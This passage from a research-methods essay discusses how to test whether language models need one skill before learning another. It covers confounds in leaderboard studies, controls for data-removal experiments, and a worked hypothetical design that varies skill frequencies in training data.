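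A second assumption is about common causes. Many models on the leaderboard are versions of the same base model with further training. Versions of a strong base model will all score high on everything, which could look like one capability affecting another. Jin and colleagues control for this by treating the base model as a common cause, and they stress that their results depend on this control. But developers also choose the data for further training. If those who add many examples of following instructions also tend to add mathematics problems, the two capabilities will rise together even among versions of the same base model, without either causing the other.

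Even if the causal order is right, it may have little to do with the order of learning. For example, a model may need to follow instructions to give its mathematics answers in the required form. Better instruction following would then raise its mathematics score without making mathematics easier to learn, which would be execution dependence without learning dependence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which also infers capabilities from leaderboard scores, describes its model as "purely observational" and lists this as a limit on causal conclusions. Such results can suggest which pairs of skills to test in a training experiment, but they can't replace the experiment.

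### Controls for experiments that remove data

An experiment that removes the data for $A$ can go wrong in several ways. Five controls deal with the most likely ones.

1. The examples of $B$ and the total number of tokens should stay the same. If removing text about $A$ also removes examples of $B$, the frequency account predicts a delay too.
2. A comparison run should lose an equal amount of unrelated text. This text should match the removed text in its subject and vocabulary as far as possible, which was the weak point of the control for "a few days".
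3. The researchers should also measure a skill that is as hard and as common as $B$ but doesn't use $A$. If it is delayed just as much, $A$ probably contributes to general progress and isn't a prerequisite for $B$ in particular. The permuted rule in chess had a similar purpose.
4. The amount removed should vary. A small remainder can be enough for a model to learn $A$, so an experiment that leaves 3% of the examples in the text may find no effect where complete removal would have a large one.
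5. The researchers should record when the model learns $B$ as well as how good it is at the end. If it hasn't learned $B$ by then, they know only that the acquisition time is later than the end of the run. Marosi and Antal treat such runs this way when they fit their curves, so the runs still count.

Researchers can vary how much a model trains on a skill without deleting any data. In chess, Marosi and Antal gave every reply to check a tenth of its usual weight in the loss, and the models became as competent as those that kept one in ten replies at full weight.

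They also compared withholding targets, where the model still reads the replies to check but isn't trained to predict them, with removing whole games that contained a check. When both methods left the same share of these replies to train on, the delay from removing games was 78% to 87% as long as the delay from withholding targets. If reading the replies without training on them had helped much, removing the games should have caused the longer delay. This result may not hold for ordinary text, because chess models can work out much of a position from the other moves.

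For a fair test, the model also has to train without the data for skill $A$ from the start. Training a finished model to lose $A$ and then checking whether it can still learn $B$ takes much less compute, but it may leave most of $A$ in place. Marosi and Antal trained chess models to do worse at replying to check, then resumed ordinary training without any check targets. Within 12 steps, the models' competence was back to between 0.81 and 0.91, while models that had never had those targets improved by less than 0.03. If a model recovers $A$ that easily, its success in learning $B$ doesn't show that it could have learned $B$ without $A$.

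### Varying both frequencies

Researchers can separate the three accounts in one experiment by varying the frequencies of the component and the composite independently. In a hypothetical experiment, separate examples of $A$ and $B$ each make up either 0.4% or 0.1% of the training data, which gives four kinds of run. Unrelated text fills the rest, so every run has the same length.

On the frequency account, suppose that a skill takes $8/f$ billion tokens to learn, where $f$ is its share in percent. That is 20 billion tokens at 0.4% and 80 billion at 0.1%. On the complexity account, $A$ always takes 20 billion and $B$ always takes 60 billion. On the prerequisite account, frequency still matters, but examples of $B$ teach the model nothing until it has learned $A$, so

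$$T_B = T_A + \frac{8}{f_B}.$$

The table shows when the model would learn each skill, in billions of tokens.

| Share of $A$ | Share of $B$ | Frequency account | Complexity account | Prerequisite account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.4% | $A$ 20, $B$ 20 | $A$ 20, $B$ 60 | $A$ 20, $B$ 40 |
| 0.4% | 0.1% | $A$ 20, $B$ 80 | $A$ 20, $B$ 60 | $A$ 20, $B$ 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | $A$ 80, $B$ 20 | $A$ 20, $B$ 60 | $A$ 80, $B$ 100 |
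| 0.1% | 0.1% | $A$ 80, $B$ 80 | $A$ 20, $B$ 60 | $A$ 80, $B$ 160 |

The most informative runs combine a rare component with a common composite, a pairing that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text. The frequency account predicts that the model will learn the composite first, at 20 billion tokens. The prerequisite account predicts that it can't learn the composite until 100 billion tokens, even though it sees four times as many examples of the composite as of the component.

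Making $A$ rarer delays $B$ by 60 billion tokens under the prerequisite account, but has no effect on $B$ under the frequency and difficulty accounts. Making $B$ rarer delays $B$ under both the frequency and prerequisite accounts. Under the Domino effect alone, making $A$ rarer would cause the model to learn $B$ earlier.

A helping prerequisite produces a weaker version of the same pattern. Suppose the model learns a quarter as much from each example of $B$ before it has learned $A$ as it does afterwards. The four acquisition times for $B$ are then 35, 95, 80 and 140 billion tokens, and making $A$ rarer delays $B$ by 45 billion tokens instead of 60.

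Each example of $B$ may also give the model some practice in $A$, which is one reason skill graphs can have arrows in both directions. The model would then learn $A$ sooner when $B$ is common, and $B$ would be delayed less than in the table. Researchers can detect this by recording when the model learns $A$ in all four kinds of run.

To measure the effect of complexity, researchers could add a second composite skill that uses the same component and is as common as $B$ but has an extra step. If the model still learned the second composite later than $B$ when $A$ was plentiful, that delay would be due to the extra step. The design should also include the unrelated control skill. If making $A$ rarer delayed $B$ by 60 billion tokens and the control by 10 billion, about 50 billion tokens of the delay would be specific to $B$.

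The experiment need not be very large. If the acquisition time of $B$ typically varies by 10 billion tokens between random starts, five runs of each kind, or 20 in total, would measure the effect of $A$ with a standard error of about 4.5 billion. Small models would be enough for a first test. Marosi and Antal have trained sets of 24 language models in which they varied the targets for several skills independently. Testing every combination of four skills at three levels would have taken 81 runs for each random start, so they used a Latin square, a balanced selection of the combinations. Their skills included closing brackets, counting and subject–verb agreement, which aren't built from one another. The same method would work for a component and its composite.

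In all the runs in the table, the model has learned $B$ by 160 billion tokens. If the researchers tested only the finished models, after 300 billion tokens, they would find no difference between the four kinds of run and might conclude that $B$ doesn't depend on $A$.
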